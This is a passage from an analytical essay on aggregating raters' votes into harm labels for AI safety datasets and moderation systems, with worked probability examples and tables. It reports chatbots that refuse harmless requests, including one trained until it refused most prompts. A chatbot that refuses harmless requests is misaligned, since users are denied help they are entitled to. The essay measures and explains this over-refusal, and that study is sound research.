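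They also used the rule to measure jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its own rules. A jailbreak counted as successful if either detector flagged the response, and the most effective one succeeded 71 percent of the time. Adding a third detector could raise that rate without any change in the chatbot's behaviour.

*ShareChat* (2025), a later collection of chatbot conversations, uses the same two detectors but reports their results separately. OpenAI's detector alone flags 2.9 percent of user turns as toxic in ShareChat and 6.05 percent in WildChat. Comparing the 2.9 percent with WildChat's combined rate of 10.46 percent would greatly exaggerate the difference.

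### Majority and unanimity

Researchers don't always use the any-rater rule for severe harms. In *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots with 100 prompts about dangers such as suicide, child abuse and physical violence. Three trained annotators labelled 3,000 responses using written guidelines, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 92 percent of the responses, so the choice of rule had a limited effect. The majority rule labelled 20 percent of responses unsafe. The any-rater rule would have raised this to at most 29 percent, and probably to about 25 percent, judging by the published kappa.

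Vidgen and colleagues used an any-category rule for one of the automatic filters they tested, OpenAI's moderation service. The service checks text for several kinds of harm, and they counted a response as unsafe if the service flagged any of them. It still caught only 29 percent of the unsafe responses, and it wrongly flagged 19 percent of the safe ones. One reason it missed so many is that it had no category for scams or illegal items, so the rule couldn't catch those harms.

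The industry group MLCommons used human majority votes to check LlamaGuard, the model that scores its safety benchmark. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the annotators disagreed with LlamaGuard on 302 of 660 responses it had flagged as unsafe and 88 of 660 it had passed as safe. If one annotator's vote had been enough to make a response unsafe, LlamaGuard would have looked less strict, because the number of false alarms could only have fallen and the number of misses could only have risen. The safety dataset *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) also relies on a majority vote, but among three AI models.

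*Aegis2.0* combines a majority rule with a union. If a majority of the human raters calls a conversation unsafe, three language models label the chatbot's response separately, because the chatbot may have refused a harmful request. The response counts as unsafe if at least two models label it unsafe, but its list of harm types includes every type that any model assigned.

The union in Aegis2.0 therefore can't raise the share of unsafe responses, although it does lengthen the lists of harms. Suppose all three models label a response unsafe and each has an independent 10 percent chance of adding "manipulation" to its list. The final list then includes manipulation 27 percent of the time. The human annotators could also mark ambiguous conversations "needs caution", so that developers could decide later whether to block such content.

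In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) built a moderation filter for Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They had three language models label 138,000 forum comments as safe or unsafe, and kept a label only when all three agreed. They chose this rule over a two-of-three majority because it gave more accurate labels, though accuracy is easier to achieve when disputed comments are left out. The models agreed that 8,375 comments, about 6 percent, were unsafe. The models split on another 38,403, which Foo and Khoo left out of the filter's training data. An any-model rule would have labelled those unsafe too, bringing the total to about 34 percent.

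Foo and Khoo also tried a fourth model, Llama 2, but dropped it because it labelled nearly every text unsafe. Its scores on 200 difficult test texts imply that it flagged all 143 unsafe ones and 53 of the 57 safe ones. If Llama 2 had been on the panel, an any-model rule would have flagged those 53 safe texts however the other models labelled them, while under a majority rule the other models could have outvoted it.

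### Does a flag start a review or settle the label?

A false flag does less damage if someone checks it before it takes effect. *ProsocialDialog* used one-vote rules both with and without this safeguard. One vote for intervention settled an item's label. In a separate quality check, three workers read each finished dialogue and could report incoherent sentences or rude feedback. If any of them did, the team had the dialogue annotated again, so a mistaken report created extra work but didn't permanently label the dialogue as faulty. The team re-annotated 13.9 percent of dialogues in the first round and 3.5 percent in the second.

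A review can also require more than one flag. *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge the safety of companion chatbots, used several models to screen conversations first. A person then reviewed all 1,595 conversations that exactly four models had flagged as unsafe, and a sample of 700 that five or more had flagged. The reviewer chose the final category, so the models' votes affected only which conversations they saw. But with such a high threshold, the reviewer never sees a harm that only one or two models notice.

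Large platforms also separate flags from decisions. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's system worked. One user's report was enough to start a review but not to remove a post. Flags from an automatic classifier also started reviews. A reviewer then cleared the post, passed it to someone else or took action, such as removing it.

Repeated reports could make a post more likely to be wrongly removed. Makhijani and colleagues note that two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs. Suppose each job went to a different reviewer and any decision to remove the post was final. If each reviewer had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly removing it, ten reports would get it removed about 40 percent of the time. Users could then report a post until a strict reviewer removed it. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), automation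 helps the company act on identical reports without reviewing the same content again, which would limit this effect.

When several reviewers judged the same content, Facebook combined their decisions with a system called CLARA instead of using the any-rater rule or a simple majority. Facebook (2020) explains that it assigned several reviewers to a task to reduce mistakes, and used CLARA both to combine their decisions and to estimate how certain the result was. *CLARA* (2020) says several reviewers are needed because people make mistakes even when they follow a set procedure. The system estimates how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake, so a flag can count for more or less depending on who raised it.

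An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10 percent of the posts in a queue break the rules, and two reviewers each catch 90 percent of those. The careful reviewer wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless posts, and the strict one wrongly flags 20 percent. They judge independently, and exactly one of them flags a post. If it was the careful reviewer, the probability that the post breaks the rules is

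(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.8) = 38 percent

If it was the strict reviewer, the probability is only 5 percent. The any-rater rule would treat both posts as violations. Meta has since developed another statistical method for combining reviewers' labels. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested it on Meta's moderation data in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*.

In some systems, a single decision in effect labels every copy of an image. Meta keeps banks of banned images and automatically removes matching copies. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a case in which the company had wrongly added a political cartoon to such a bank. Of the 215 users who appealed the removals, 98 percent won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

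Under Meta's cross-check programme, if Meta identifies a selected user's post as a violation, the post stays up until further review. The Oversight Board criticised this as unequal treatment, because posts by ordinary users are much less likely to reach reviewers who can apply the full range of Meta's rules. A finding that only leads to further review for a selected user could therefore decide the outcome for an ordinary user.

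Further review helps only if the next reviewer is likely to notice the mistake. The Oversight Board looked at three posts from the abortion debate that used phrases such as "we will kill you" to mock the other side. Meta removed them as threats, and six of the seven human moderators who handled them were wrong. The Board chose these cases after users appealed, so they are weak evidence of how often moderators make mistakes. But they show that several people can misread the same words in the same way, and when most raters do, a majority vote gives the wrong label, as the any-rater rule does.

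### When is missing a harm worse than a false flag?

If someone may be about to die, many people would accept several false alarms to avoid one miss. As with medical tests, the number of false alarms depends mainly on each rater's false-alarm rate.

Suppose three raters read 10,000 messages, of which 100 are real emergencies, and each rater recognises an emergency 80 percent of the time. If the category is narrow, a rater might mistake a harmless message for an emergency 0.2 percent of the time. If it is broad and vague, the figure might be 5 percent. With independent votes, the expected results are:

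| Rule | Emergencies found | False labels, narrow category | False labels, broad category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rater | 99 | 59 | 1,412 |
| Majority | 90 | Fewer than 1 | 72 |

The any-rater rule finds about ten more emergencies with either category. For each extra emergency found, it adds about 6 false labels with the narrow category and 140 with the broad one. If there were 10 emergencies instead of 100, it would add about ten times as many false labels for each extra one found. So a rule meant for rare emergencies also needs a definition that raters seldom apply to harmless messages by mistake.

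In *ProsocialDialog*, "needs intervention" means that someone must act immediately to remedy harm or to avert danger to life, health or property. This narrow definition fits the argument for not missing a case, but the examples given to the workers include illegal activities and "medical or health issues" in general. A worker who takes the examples literally could vote for intervention when someone mentions shoplifting or a migraine, and that vote would override the other two.

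Toxicity and inappropriate language are even broader categories. Many people would disagree about individual cases, and missing one often does only modest harm. The severity argument therefore gives little support to the one-vote rules that Leite, Ziegenbein and their colleagues chose, and neither team relied on it. The case for the Brazilian labels is better if moderators check every alert, but their time is limited, and the rule would send them 44 percent of the tweets in that dataset.

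Meta has also begun to treat violations differently by severity. In a video quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that the company's filters had scanned for any policy violation and removed too much by mistake. He said Meta would now focus them on illegal and high-severity violations, and act on less severe ones only after someone reported them.

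The share of raters who flag a comment matters, as does the comment's severity. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) suggests that missing a comment that 90 percent of raters consider a violation is worse than missing one that only 60 percent do. The any-rater rule treats both comments the same.

A project can also reduce misses by giving raters better instructions, without letting one vote decide. Vidgen and colleagues tested their guidelines in several rounds to settle disagreements about difficult cases before the annotators labelled the responses. The any-rater rule helps only when at least one rater recognises a real emergency, and better instructions can make all of them more likely to do so.

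### Does the rule protect minorities?

Majority voting can discard judgements that are neither careless nor unusual. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed about 950 posts, roughly half the test set. All three thought 42.6 percent of these posts were harmful but disagreed about whether they were hate speech or merely offensive.

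The workers had also highlighted the words that led to their decisions. The researchers compared pairs of workers who had given different labels to these hate-or-offensive posts. In 58 percent of the pairs, the words both workers highlighted made up more than half of the words either one highlighted. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the workers probably read the posts alike but disagreed about where offence becomes hate. This is plausible, although a careless reader would also highlight an obvious slur.

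The finding is a reason to doubt majority labels, but it gives the any-rater rule little support. No worker called the hate-or-offensive posts normal, so every rule that only separates harmful posts from harmless ones labels them all harmful. The maximum-severity rule would change the outcome by labelling them all hate speech. The any-rater rule could change the labels only of the other 545 disputed posts, where at least one worker saw no harm, and the comparison of highlighted words did not include those posts.

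Lone flags can have different causes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* fits a simple set of rules to each DICES rater's verdicts and compares them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters misunderstood the task, which was to judge the chatbot, and flagged conversations because the user had written something harmful, although the chatbot had replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the written policy did not settle whether that was acceptable.

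The study also found differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters as a group called this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe. A majority vote across all raters would hide that difference.

The any-rater rule preserves such differences but mixes them with mistakes, and researchers can't tell the two apart from three votes. Suppose 10 percent of raters sincerely object to a post. Three raters then produce exactly one flag 24 percent of the time. The result is the same if nobody objects but every rater has a 10 percent chance of misreading the post. Even fifty anonymous votes would include about five flags in either case. To distinguish the two, researchers need to see how the same people judge many similar posts, or to know something about their backgrounds. HateXplain has three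 votes per post and no background information on the raters, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a two-to-one split in it could be one person's misreading.

When raters apply a written policy, a sincere minority view isn't supposed to affect the label. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* points out that many platforms treat their detailed policies as having correct answers. If such a policy neglects a minority's concerns, the remedy is to change the policy, because a reviewer who applies a different standard will protect that minority only on the posts that reviewer happens to see.

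The any-rater rule also gives power to the strictest rater on the panel, who may have no connection with the people a post attacks. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of the rater pool, and 60 percent of its members would flag a certain post, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. With three random raters, the rule labels the post harmful 28 percent of the time, but at least one minority member flags it only 17 percent of the time. If all three raters came from the minority, a majority of them would flag the post 65 percent of the time, so choosing who rates the post does much more for this group than lowering the threshold.

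Real panels have the same limitation. Leite and colleagues chose their 42 volunteers partly for demographic balance, but only five were Black. If they assigned tweets to volunteers at random, about 68 percent of the tweets had no Black rater, and no voting rule can reflect a view that nobody on the panel holds. Ziegenbein and colleagues chose the three applicants whose trial ratings correlated best with those of experts. That is a sensible way to find reliable raters, but it makes the panel less likely to include an unusual perspective.

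Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from the communities that the content concerns. They warn that this exposes raters to abuse aimed at their own group, and call for fair pay, content warnings and mental health support. They also propose replacing the choice between "hate" and "offensive" with a graded scale, and sending disputed posts to human reviewers.

Minorities can also suffer from too many flags. Members of a group may reclaim a slur and use it among themselves in a friendly way. If two raters from the group recognise this but an outsider flags the post, the any-rater rule still labels it harmful. ProsocialDialog uses labels that describe how a chatbot should respond, because calling sensitive subjects such as minority identity "unsafe" can stigmatise and exclude people.

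*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* proposes a more targeted method, which learns rules from each demographic group's majority vote and adds those of under-represented groups to the rules learned from everyone. An item would count as unsafe if it met any of the rules. Because the rules come from majority votes, one careless person could rarely decide the result. In a group of 20 where each member has a 10 percent chance of flagging a harmless item by mistake, a majority would almost never flag it, while at least one member would do so 88 percent of the time. But adding a group can still only increase the number of items counted as unsafe. If a group thinks that everyone else is wrong to flag its way of speaking, the method gives that judgement no weight.

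## What does a model learn from labels made this way?

Many projects use their harm labels to train a classifier, a model that estimates from the text alone how likely a harmful label is. Leite and colleagues trained theirs on the any-rater labels of their Brazilian tweets. Such a classifier learns to predict whether at least one person on a panel the size of the original one would flag the text, which can be likely even when most people would not flag it.

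### The threshold built into the labels

Suppose the training data contain thousands of prompts like the cyanide question, all with the same flag propensity p, and n independent raters judge each one. By the growth formula, a share 1 − (1 − p)^n of these prompts get a harmful label. Training rewards a classifier for giving high probability to the label each example has. For prompts that it can't tell apart, its best estimate is therefore the share labelled harmful. If it predicts whichever label is likelier, it calls these prompts harmful when

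1 − (1 − p)^n > 1/2

which is the same as

p > 1 − 2^(−1/n)

| Panel size | Propensity above which the classifier predicts "harmful" | Cutoff needed to restore a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 21% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 13% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 7% | 99.9% |

The cyanide question has a propensity of 20 percent, just below the threshold for three raters. With five raters, the classifier calls it harmful, although four in five people would not flag it. The project would have got the same threshold as with five raters if it had collected one vote per item from raters whose odds of flagging any given item were almost seven times as high.

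Under majority rule with an odd panel, the threshold stays at 50 percent for any panel size, because an item that half of raters would flag is equally likely to be labelled harmful or not. But majority labels affect the classifier's confidence. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyse a simplified model in which raters vote independently and share one underlying standard. A classifier trained on majority labels finds the right boundary, but its probabilities estimate how likely the panel is to flag an item, not how likely a single rater is. If 70 percent of people would flag an item, a majority of five does so 84 percent of the time, and the classifier's estimate is close to that. Any-rater labels raise the estimate to 99.8 percent and also move the boundary.

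A developer who knows the panel size could undo the shift by raising the cutoff, as the last column of the table shows, but the classifier's probabilities would have to be very accurate. With five raters, an item that 40 percent of people would flag has a 92 percent chance of a harmful label, and one that 60 percent would flag has a 99 percent chance. A small error in the classifier's estimate could put either item on the wrong side of a 96.9 percent cutoff.

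The derivation also assumes that the classifier can distinguish items with different propensities. Suppose it can't distinguish prompts that nobody would flag from an equal number that 40 percent of raters would flag. The average propensity is 20 percent, but only 46 percent of the prompts get a harmful label from five raters, so the classifier passes them all. If one fixed panel rates every item, the classifier learns to flag whatever any member of that panel would flag.

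A classifier's predictions can jump even when the labels change gradually with panel size. In the earlier two-type example, 80 percent of items had a propensity of 2 percent and the rest had 45 percent, and the share of harmful labels rose smoothly as raters were added. A classifier that separates the two types perfectly would label no items harmful with one rater, 20 percent of items with 2 to 34 raters, and every item with 35 or more.

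### What if some items get more raters than others?

When panel sizes differ within a dataset, the threshold differs too. It is 16 percent for an item with four raters and about 1 percent for an item with sixty. The classifier isn't given the number of raters, but its input includes the words and topics that go with larger panels.

Arhin and colleagues list unequal panels among the problems they found in toxic text datasets, and their counts show how closely panel size can track the label. In the Jigsaw data, they count a comment as offensive if at least half of its raters called it toxic:

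| Raters per comment | Comments | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,185,412 | 0.3% |
| 5–10 | 542,226 | 11% |
| 11–20 | 1,333 | 25% |
| 21–50 | 5,874 | 42% |
| 51–75 | 54,084 | 72% |
| 76–100 | 14,561 | 85% |

A rule that requires half of the raters to flag a comment doesn't steadily raise the harm rate as panels grow, so most of this pattern must come from which comments got extra raters. Jigsaw attributed the largest panels to its sampling and its efforts to improve accuracy, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Under the any-rater rule, adding raters would also raise the harm rate. A comment that 2 percent of people would flag has an 8 percent chance of a harmful label from four raters and a 70 percent chance from sixty.

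The link is even stronger in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which Arhin and colleagues also examined. Of its 8,869 posts with four or more raters, 99.8 percent count as offensive, compared with 32 percent of the posts with exactly three.

User reports can create the same link on a platform. Suppose 5 percent of moderators would object to an ordinary post about a religious festival, and the same share would object to one about football. Opponents of the religion keep reporting the festival posts, so 15 moderators see each of those and three see each football post. Under the any-rater rule, 54 percent of the festival posts get a harmful label, against 14 percent of the football posts. A classifier trained on these labels would generally label festival posts harmful, including ones nobody has reported.

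The Oversight Board described a post with pictures of derogatory Arabic words that five different moderators reviewed in turn. The first left it up and the second removed it. The third restored it after the user appealed, the fourth removed it after another report, and the fifth upheld the removal. If only the first moderator had reviewed the post, it would have entered a training set as harmless. Under the any-rater rule, the second moderator's decision would have been enough to label it harmful, and the successful appeal could not have changed that label.

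This distortion arises when items get extra raters for reasons such as user reports, keywords or a rater marking the item "unsure". Raters added only after a disagreement can't cause it, because the item already has a flag.

### A partial test on Turkish tweets

In *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025) trained classifiers on labels made by combining the same votes in different ways. Their data are 11,021 Turkish tweets on subjects such as refugees, Greece and LGBTQ+ people. Three annotators read each tweet and chose either "no hate speech" or one or more of five kinds of hate speech.

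The simplest version of the task has two classes, hate and no hate, and every kind of hate that an annotator ticks counts as a vote for hate. If one annotator ticks both "insult" and "threat" and the other two choose "no hate speech", the vote is tied at two each. Three annotators can tie only in this way, unless someone combines "no hate speech" with a kind of hate. About 10 percent of tweets had no clear winner.

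Taking the maximum of the tied labels makes such a tweet hateful on the word of one annotator, as the any-rater rule would. It is a mild form of the rule, because a lone annotator who ticks only one kind of hate still loses by two votes to one. Taking the minimum makes the tied tweets harmless. Dehghan and colleagues trained BERTurk, a Turkish language model, on 80 percent of the data and tested it on two sets drawn from the rest:

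| Tied tweets in the training data | Accuracy on unanimous tweets | Accuracy on all tweets with a clear winner |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hate (maximum) | 87.7% | 83.6% |
| Left out | 89.6% | 83.2% |
| Labelled no hate (minimum) | 93.9% | 82.5% |

Labelling ties as hate instead of no hate lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on the tweets that all annotators agreed about. When annotators agreed, it was usually that a tweet was harmless, so extra false alarms are the most likely reason, although the paper doesn't separate false alarms from misses. On the wider set, taking the maximum label was 1.1 points more accurate, but that difference amounts to at most 24 tweets and could be due to chance.

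The 6.2-point gap also depends on how the votes are counted. In another version, an annotator who ticked several kinds of hate split one vote among them. The minimum then led by only 0.7 points on unanimous tweets, and the maximum led by 2.3 points on the wider set. Neither test set includes tied tweets, so we can't tell from these results whether the lone annotators were right about those tweets.

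### From labels to refusals

Harm labels can lead a chatbot to refuse harmless requests in several ways, most directly through a filter. Many chatbots run each prompt through a separate classifier, and if the classifier labels the prompt harmful, the user gets a refusal regardless of what the chatbot would have written. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that one such filter, Llama Guard, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, including 22 of the 1,000 from OR-Bench, a test designed to provoke over-refusal. No evidence links these errors to any-rater labels, but a filter that had learned the five-rater threshold of 13 percent would reject the cyanide question every time.

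Prompt labels can also determine which responses a chatbot is trained to give. In safety fine-tuning, developers train a model on prompts paired with the desired responses, and a prompt labelled harmful is usually paired with a refusal. With five raters, about two thirds of prompts like the cyanide question would be paired with a refusal under the any-rater rule, compared with about 6 percent under majority rule.

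In reinforcement learning, the labels affect the chatbot less directly, through a reward model that scores its responses. Training then makes high-scoring responses more common. Suppose an answer scores 1 point for being helpful, minus twice the estimated probability that it is harmful, and a refusal scores 0. Suppose also that 20 percent of raters would flag an answer to the cyanide question. With five raters, a reward model trained on majority labels estimates the probability of harm at about 6 percent, so answering scores 0.88. A reward model trained on any-rater labels estimates it at 67 percent, so answering scores -0.34 and the chatbot learns to refuse.

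Qwen (2025), the team behind the Qwen language models, tried something close to this with its classifier, Qwen3Guard. To build the training labels, the team first trained two versions of the classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flagged text more readily than the other. It then labelled texts "controversial" when the two versions disagreed. Counting these texts as unsafe is roughly an any-rater rule with the two models as raters, and counting them as safe is roughly a unanimity rule, although a larger model later corrected some of the labels.

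How well the largest Qwen3Guard model matches other people's labels depends heavily on whether controversial prompts are counted as unsafe. The F1 score measures this match on a scale from 0 to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms. On OpenAI's moderation test, the model scored 69 with controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 81 with them counted as safe. On the Aegis test, whose labels follow a stricter policy, it scored 91 with them counted as unsafe and 76 with them counted as safe.

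The team then used a mid-sized Qwen3Guard classifier to train a small chatbot. A response earned 1 point if the classifier judged both the response and its reasoning safe, and 0 if either was unsafe or controversial. The chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, but Qwen doesn't report their refusal rates separately. If the 96.6 percent covers all 2,210 prompts, the chatbot answered about 75. Even if all of those were harmless, it refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless prompts, or 64 percent.

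These refusals aren't good evidence against strict labels, because the reward gave the chatbot no reason to answer anything. Every training prompt was harmful, and a refusal earned the maximum reward. When Qwen added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the refusal rate fell to 5.3 percent. But the new reward also appears to penalise only unsafe responses, where the old one penalised controversial ones too, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

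### Has anyone tested the whole route?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined the same raters' votes under different rules, trained a chatbot on each resulting set of labels, and counted how often each chatbot refused harmless requests. The claim that any-rater labels cause over-refusal is therefore inferred from evidence about the separate steps.

The nearest experiment is by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender on a five-point scale, with about three raters per response. They then fine-tuned seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combined in five ways, and had another model score the toxicity of the output:

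| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, uncombined | −0.242 |
| Average | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Part of the pattern may be due to the amount of data. Raters disagreed on 85 percent of the responses, so requiring full agreement left only about 260 of 1,761. But the average worked much better than the first rater's score, even though both give one label per response, so the method of combining ratings probably matters too.

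Ali and colleagues didn't test the any-rater or maximum-severity rule, and they didn't measure refusals. A refusal is rarely toxic, so a model that refused harmless requests more often could score better on their scale.

### What else causes over-refusal?

Chatbots can refuse harmless requests even when every training label is correct. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed a small model through ordinary safety training on toxic prompts paired with refusals. As the model learned to refuse these prompts, it answered far fewer of 250 harmless prompts that sounded toxic.

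Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, propose an explanation based on gradients, which describe how each training example changes the model's parameters. Let g_harm be the average gradient for refusing harmful prompts, and let g_refuse and g_help be the gradients for refusing and for answering one harmless prompt. A small training step of size η on the harmful prompts changes the log-odds that the model refuses the harmless prompt, rather than giving the helpful answer, by about

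η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

The dot product is positive when g_harm is more closely aligned with g_refuse than with g_help. Chen and colleagues found this for harmless prompts that sound risky in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Learning to refuse a request for a poison recipe therefore also makes the model more likely to refuse the cyanide question, even if nobody labelled that question harmful.

The wording of training data also contributes to false refusals. Harmful training prompts contain plenty of innocent phrasing, which *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) isolates by deleting only the words that express harmful intent. In the model's internal representations, the harmless questions it refused were closer to these leftover phrases than the harmless questions it answered were. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes false refusals partly to the stock refusal statements in the responses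 used for safety training.

A fair test of the any-rater rule would change only how votes become labels, keeping the prompts, votes, wording of refusals and reward for helpfulness the same. It would also need to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the data's balance, because any-rater labels leave fewer safe examples. Doubling the proportion of safe examples made Qwen's classifier pass some borderline items it had previously flagged. The test would also need to keep the definition of a refusal fixed. *Refuse without Refusal* used a stricter test for false refusals than for safety, because its safety test counted vague alternatives as compliance.

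According to the threshold formula, switching from majority to any-rater labels with five raters should mainly add refusals of requests that 13 to 50 percent of people would flag. With ten raters, the lower limit should drop to about 7 percent. If the extra refusals were just as common among requests that nobody would flag, the drop in the threshold could not explain them.

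## Which rule fits the costs of error and stays stable as raters are added?

If every item has a correct label, a rule can miss a harmful item or label a harmless one harmful. Requiring more flags reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Suppose a project labels 1,000 prompts, and 50 of them are harmful by its guidelines. Five raters judge every prompt independently. Each rater catches 60 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones.

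| Flags required | Harmful prompts missed | False harmful labels | Precision | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 215 | 19% | 220 | 266 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 21 | 68% | 65 | 457 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 97% | 160 | 1,588 |

Precision is the share of harmful labels that are correct. The cost columns count each false label as 1.

The any-rater rule misses almost no harmful prompts, but it labels 264 prompts harmful when only 50 are. Compared with a two-flag rule, it finds 3.8 more harmful prompts and adds 193 false labels, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 50 times as bad as a false label. Requiring two flags instead of three finds 11.5 more harmful prompts and adds 20 false labels, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false label. People who disagree widely about how bad a miss is could therefore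 still agree on the two-flag rule.

These break-even points depend heavily on the false-flag rate. If each rater wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, the any-rater rule would be better than the two-flag rule when a miss was more than 12 times as bad as a false label. If each rater wrongly flagged 10 percent, a miss would have to be more than 81 times as bad.

A project that can't tolerate misses could also add raters and raise the threshold. With ten raters and three flags required, it would miss 0.6 harmful prompts and make 11 false labels. That is about as few misses as with five raters and one flag required, and a twentieth of the false labels, but it takes 5,000 more ratings. With ten raters and only one flag required, the false labels would rise to 381.

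### How many flags should a rule require?

Let s be the rate at which raters catch harmful items, f the rate at which they flag harmless ones, and h the share of items that are harmful. If k of n independent raters flag an item, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is harmful:

odds = h/(1 − h) × (s/f)^k × ((1 − s)/(1 − f))^(n − k)

In the example, each flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by 12, and each pass multiplies them by 0.42. A prompt flagged by one of five raters has a 2 percent probability of being harmful, lower than the 5 percent for an unrated prompt, because the four passes together reduce the odds more than the one flag raises them.

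Let C be the cost of a miss, measured in false labels. A harmful label has the lower expected cost when C times the odds is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the rule:

k ln(s/f) + (n − k) ln((1 − s)/(1 − f)) > ln((1 − h)/(hC))

With the error rates from the example, it requires these numbers of flags:

| Panel size | A miss costs 1 false label | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
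| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 100 | 27 | 27 | 26 |

One flag is the right threshold for some small panels when missing harmful content is much worse than falsely labelling harmless content. With ten raters, it would be right only if a miss were more than about 3,800 times as bad as a false label.

As panels grow, the required share of flags settles near 26 percent whatever the costs are. The left side of the inequality adds up evidence from every rater, while the right side, which contains the costs and the share of harmful items, stays the same. With enough raters, the evidence outweighs it, and the threshold approaches the share at which flags and non-flags cancel out:

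k/n = ln((1 − f)/(1 − s)) / [ln(s/f) + ln((1 − f)/(1 − s))]

This share depends only on the raters' error rates. It always lies between f and s, so 26 percent is not a universal figure.

The same reasoning gives each rater a separate weight if some are more accurate than others. Li, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models*, show that a rater who is right with probability w, on harmful and harmless items alike, should get a weight of ln(w/(1 − w)). A rater who is right 90 percent of the time then outweighs five who are each right 60 percent.

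### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Requiring two flags instead of one only delays the inflation. The table shows how often an item that 10 percent of raters would flag gets a harmful label:

| Rule | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| At least two flags | 8% | 26% | 61% |
| At least 26% of raters | 8% | 7% | 1% |

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that a growing committee eventually approves every proposal if approval requires any fixed number of votes. The same result holds for harm labels, with flags in place of approval votes. A proportional quorum avoids this because the harmful-label rate settles at the share of items whose flag propensity is above the quorum.

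A proportional quorum still gives uneven harm rates for small panels, because the number of flags required has to be rounded up to a whole number. With a 25 percent quorum, an item that each rater has a 10 percent chance of flagging is labelled harmful 34 percent of the time with four raters, 8 percent with five, 19 percent with eight and 5 percent with nine. A project that uses such a quorum should keep its panel size constant, or at least avoid comparing harm rates across different sizes.

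Majority rule is also a proportional quorum, but its 50 percent threshold can be too high. In the example with 50 raters, majority rule would miss about 10 percent of harmful prompts, whereas requiring 14 flags would produce almost no errors of either kind. If each rater caught fewer than half of the harmful prompts, majority rule would miss more of them as the panel grew.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, which analysed an experiment where students judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells. When only 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1 percent of them. Majority votes missed even more, and their miss rate rose as the panel grew from one student to seven.

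People tend to say "no" more often when positives are rare, as they usually are in ordinary chatbot traffic. Epping and colleagues found two ways to reduce this tendency in a field experiment where 20 percent of the unlabelled images were cancerous. One was to give workers feedback on practice images, half of which were cancerous. The other was to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no.

Overall accuracy can hide such failures, since a project that labels all 1,000 prompts in the example harmless is right 95 percent of the time. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) work out in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* when a majority vote of many raters recovers the rare class as well as the common one. If some raters recognise 80 percent of the rare items and the rest recognise none, the skilled raters must make up more than 62.5 percent of the crowd. A lower quorum needs fewer skilled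 raters but gives more influence to people who flag harmless items.

Cutting ratings to save money can affect the majority and any-rater rules differently. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which image ratings will disagree with the majority and cancels them in advance. In simulations, it removed over 35 percent of repeat ratings and preserved more than 99.9 percent of the majority labels. The same cuts could change many labels under the any-rater rule, because a lone flag is the kind of rating the system tries to cancel.

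### Raters who make the same mistakes

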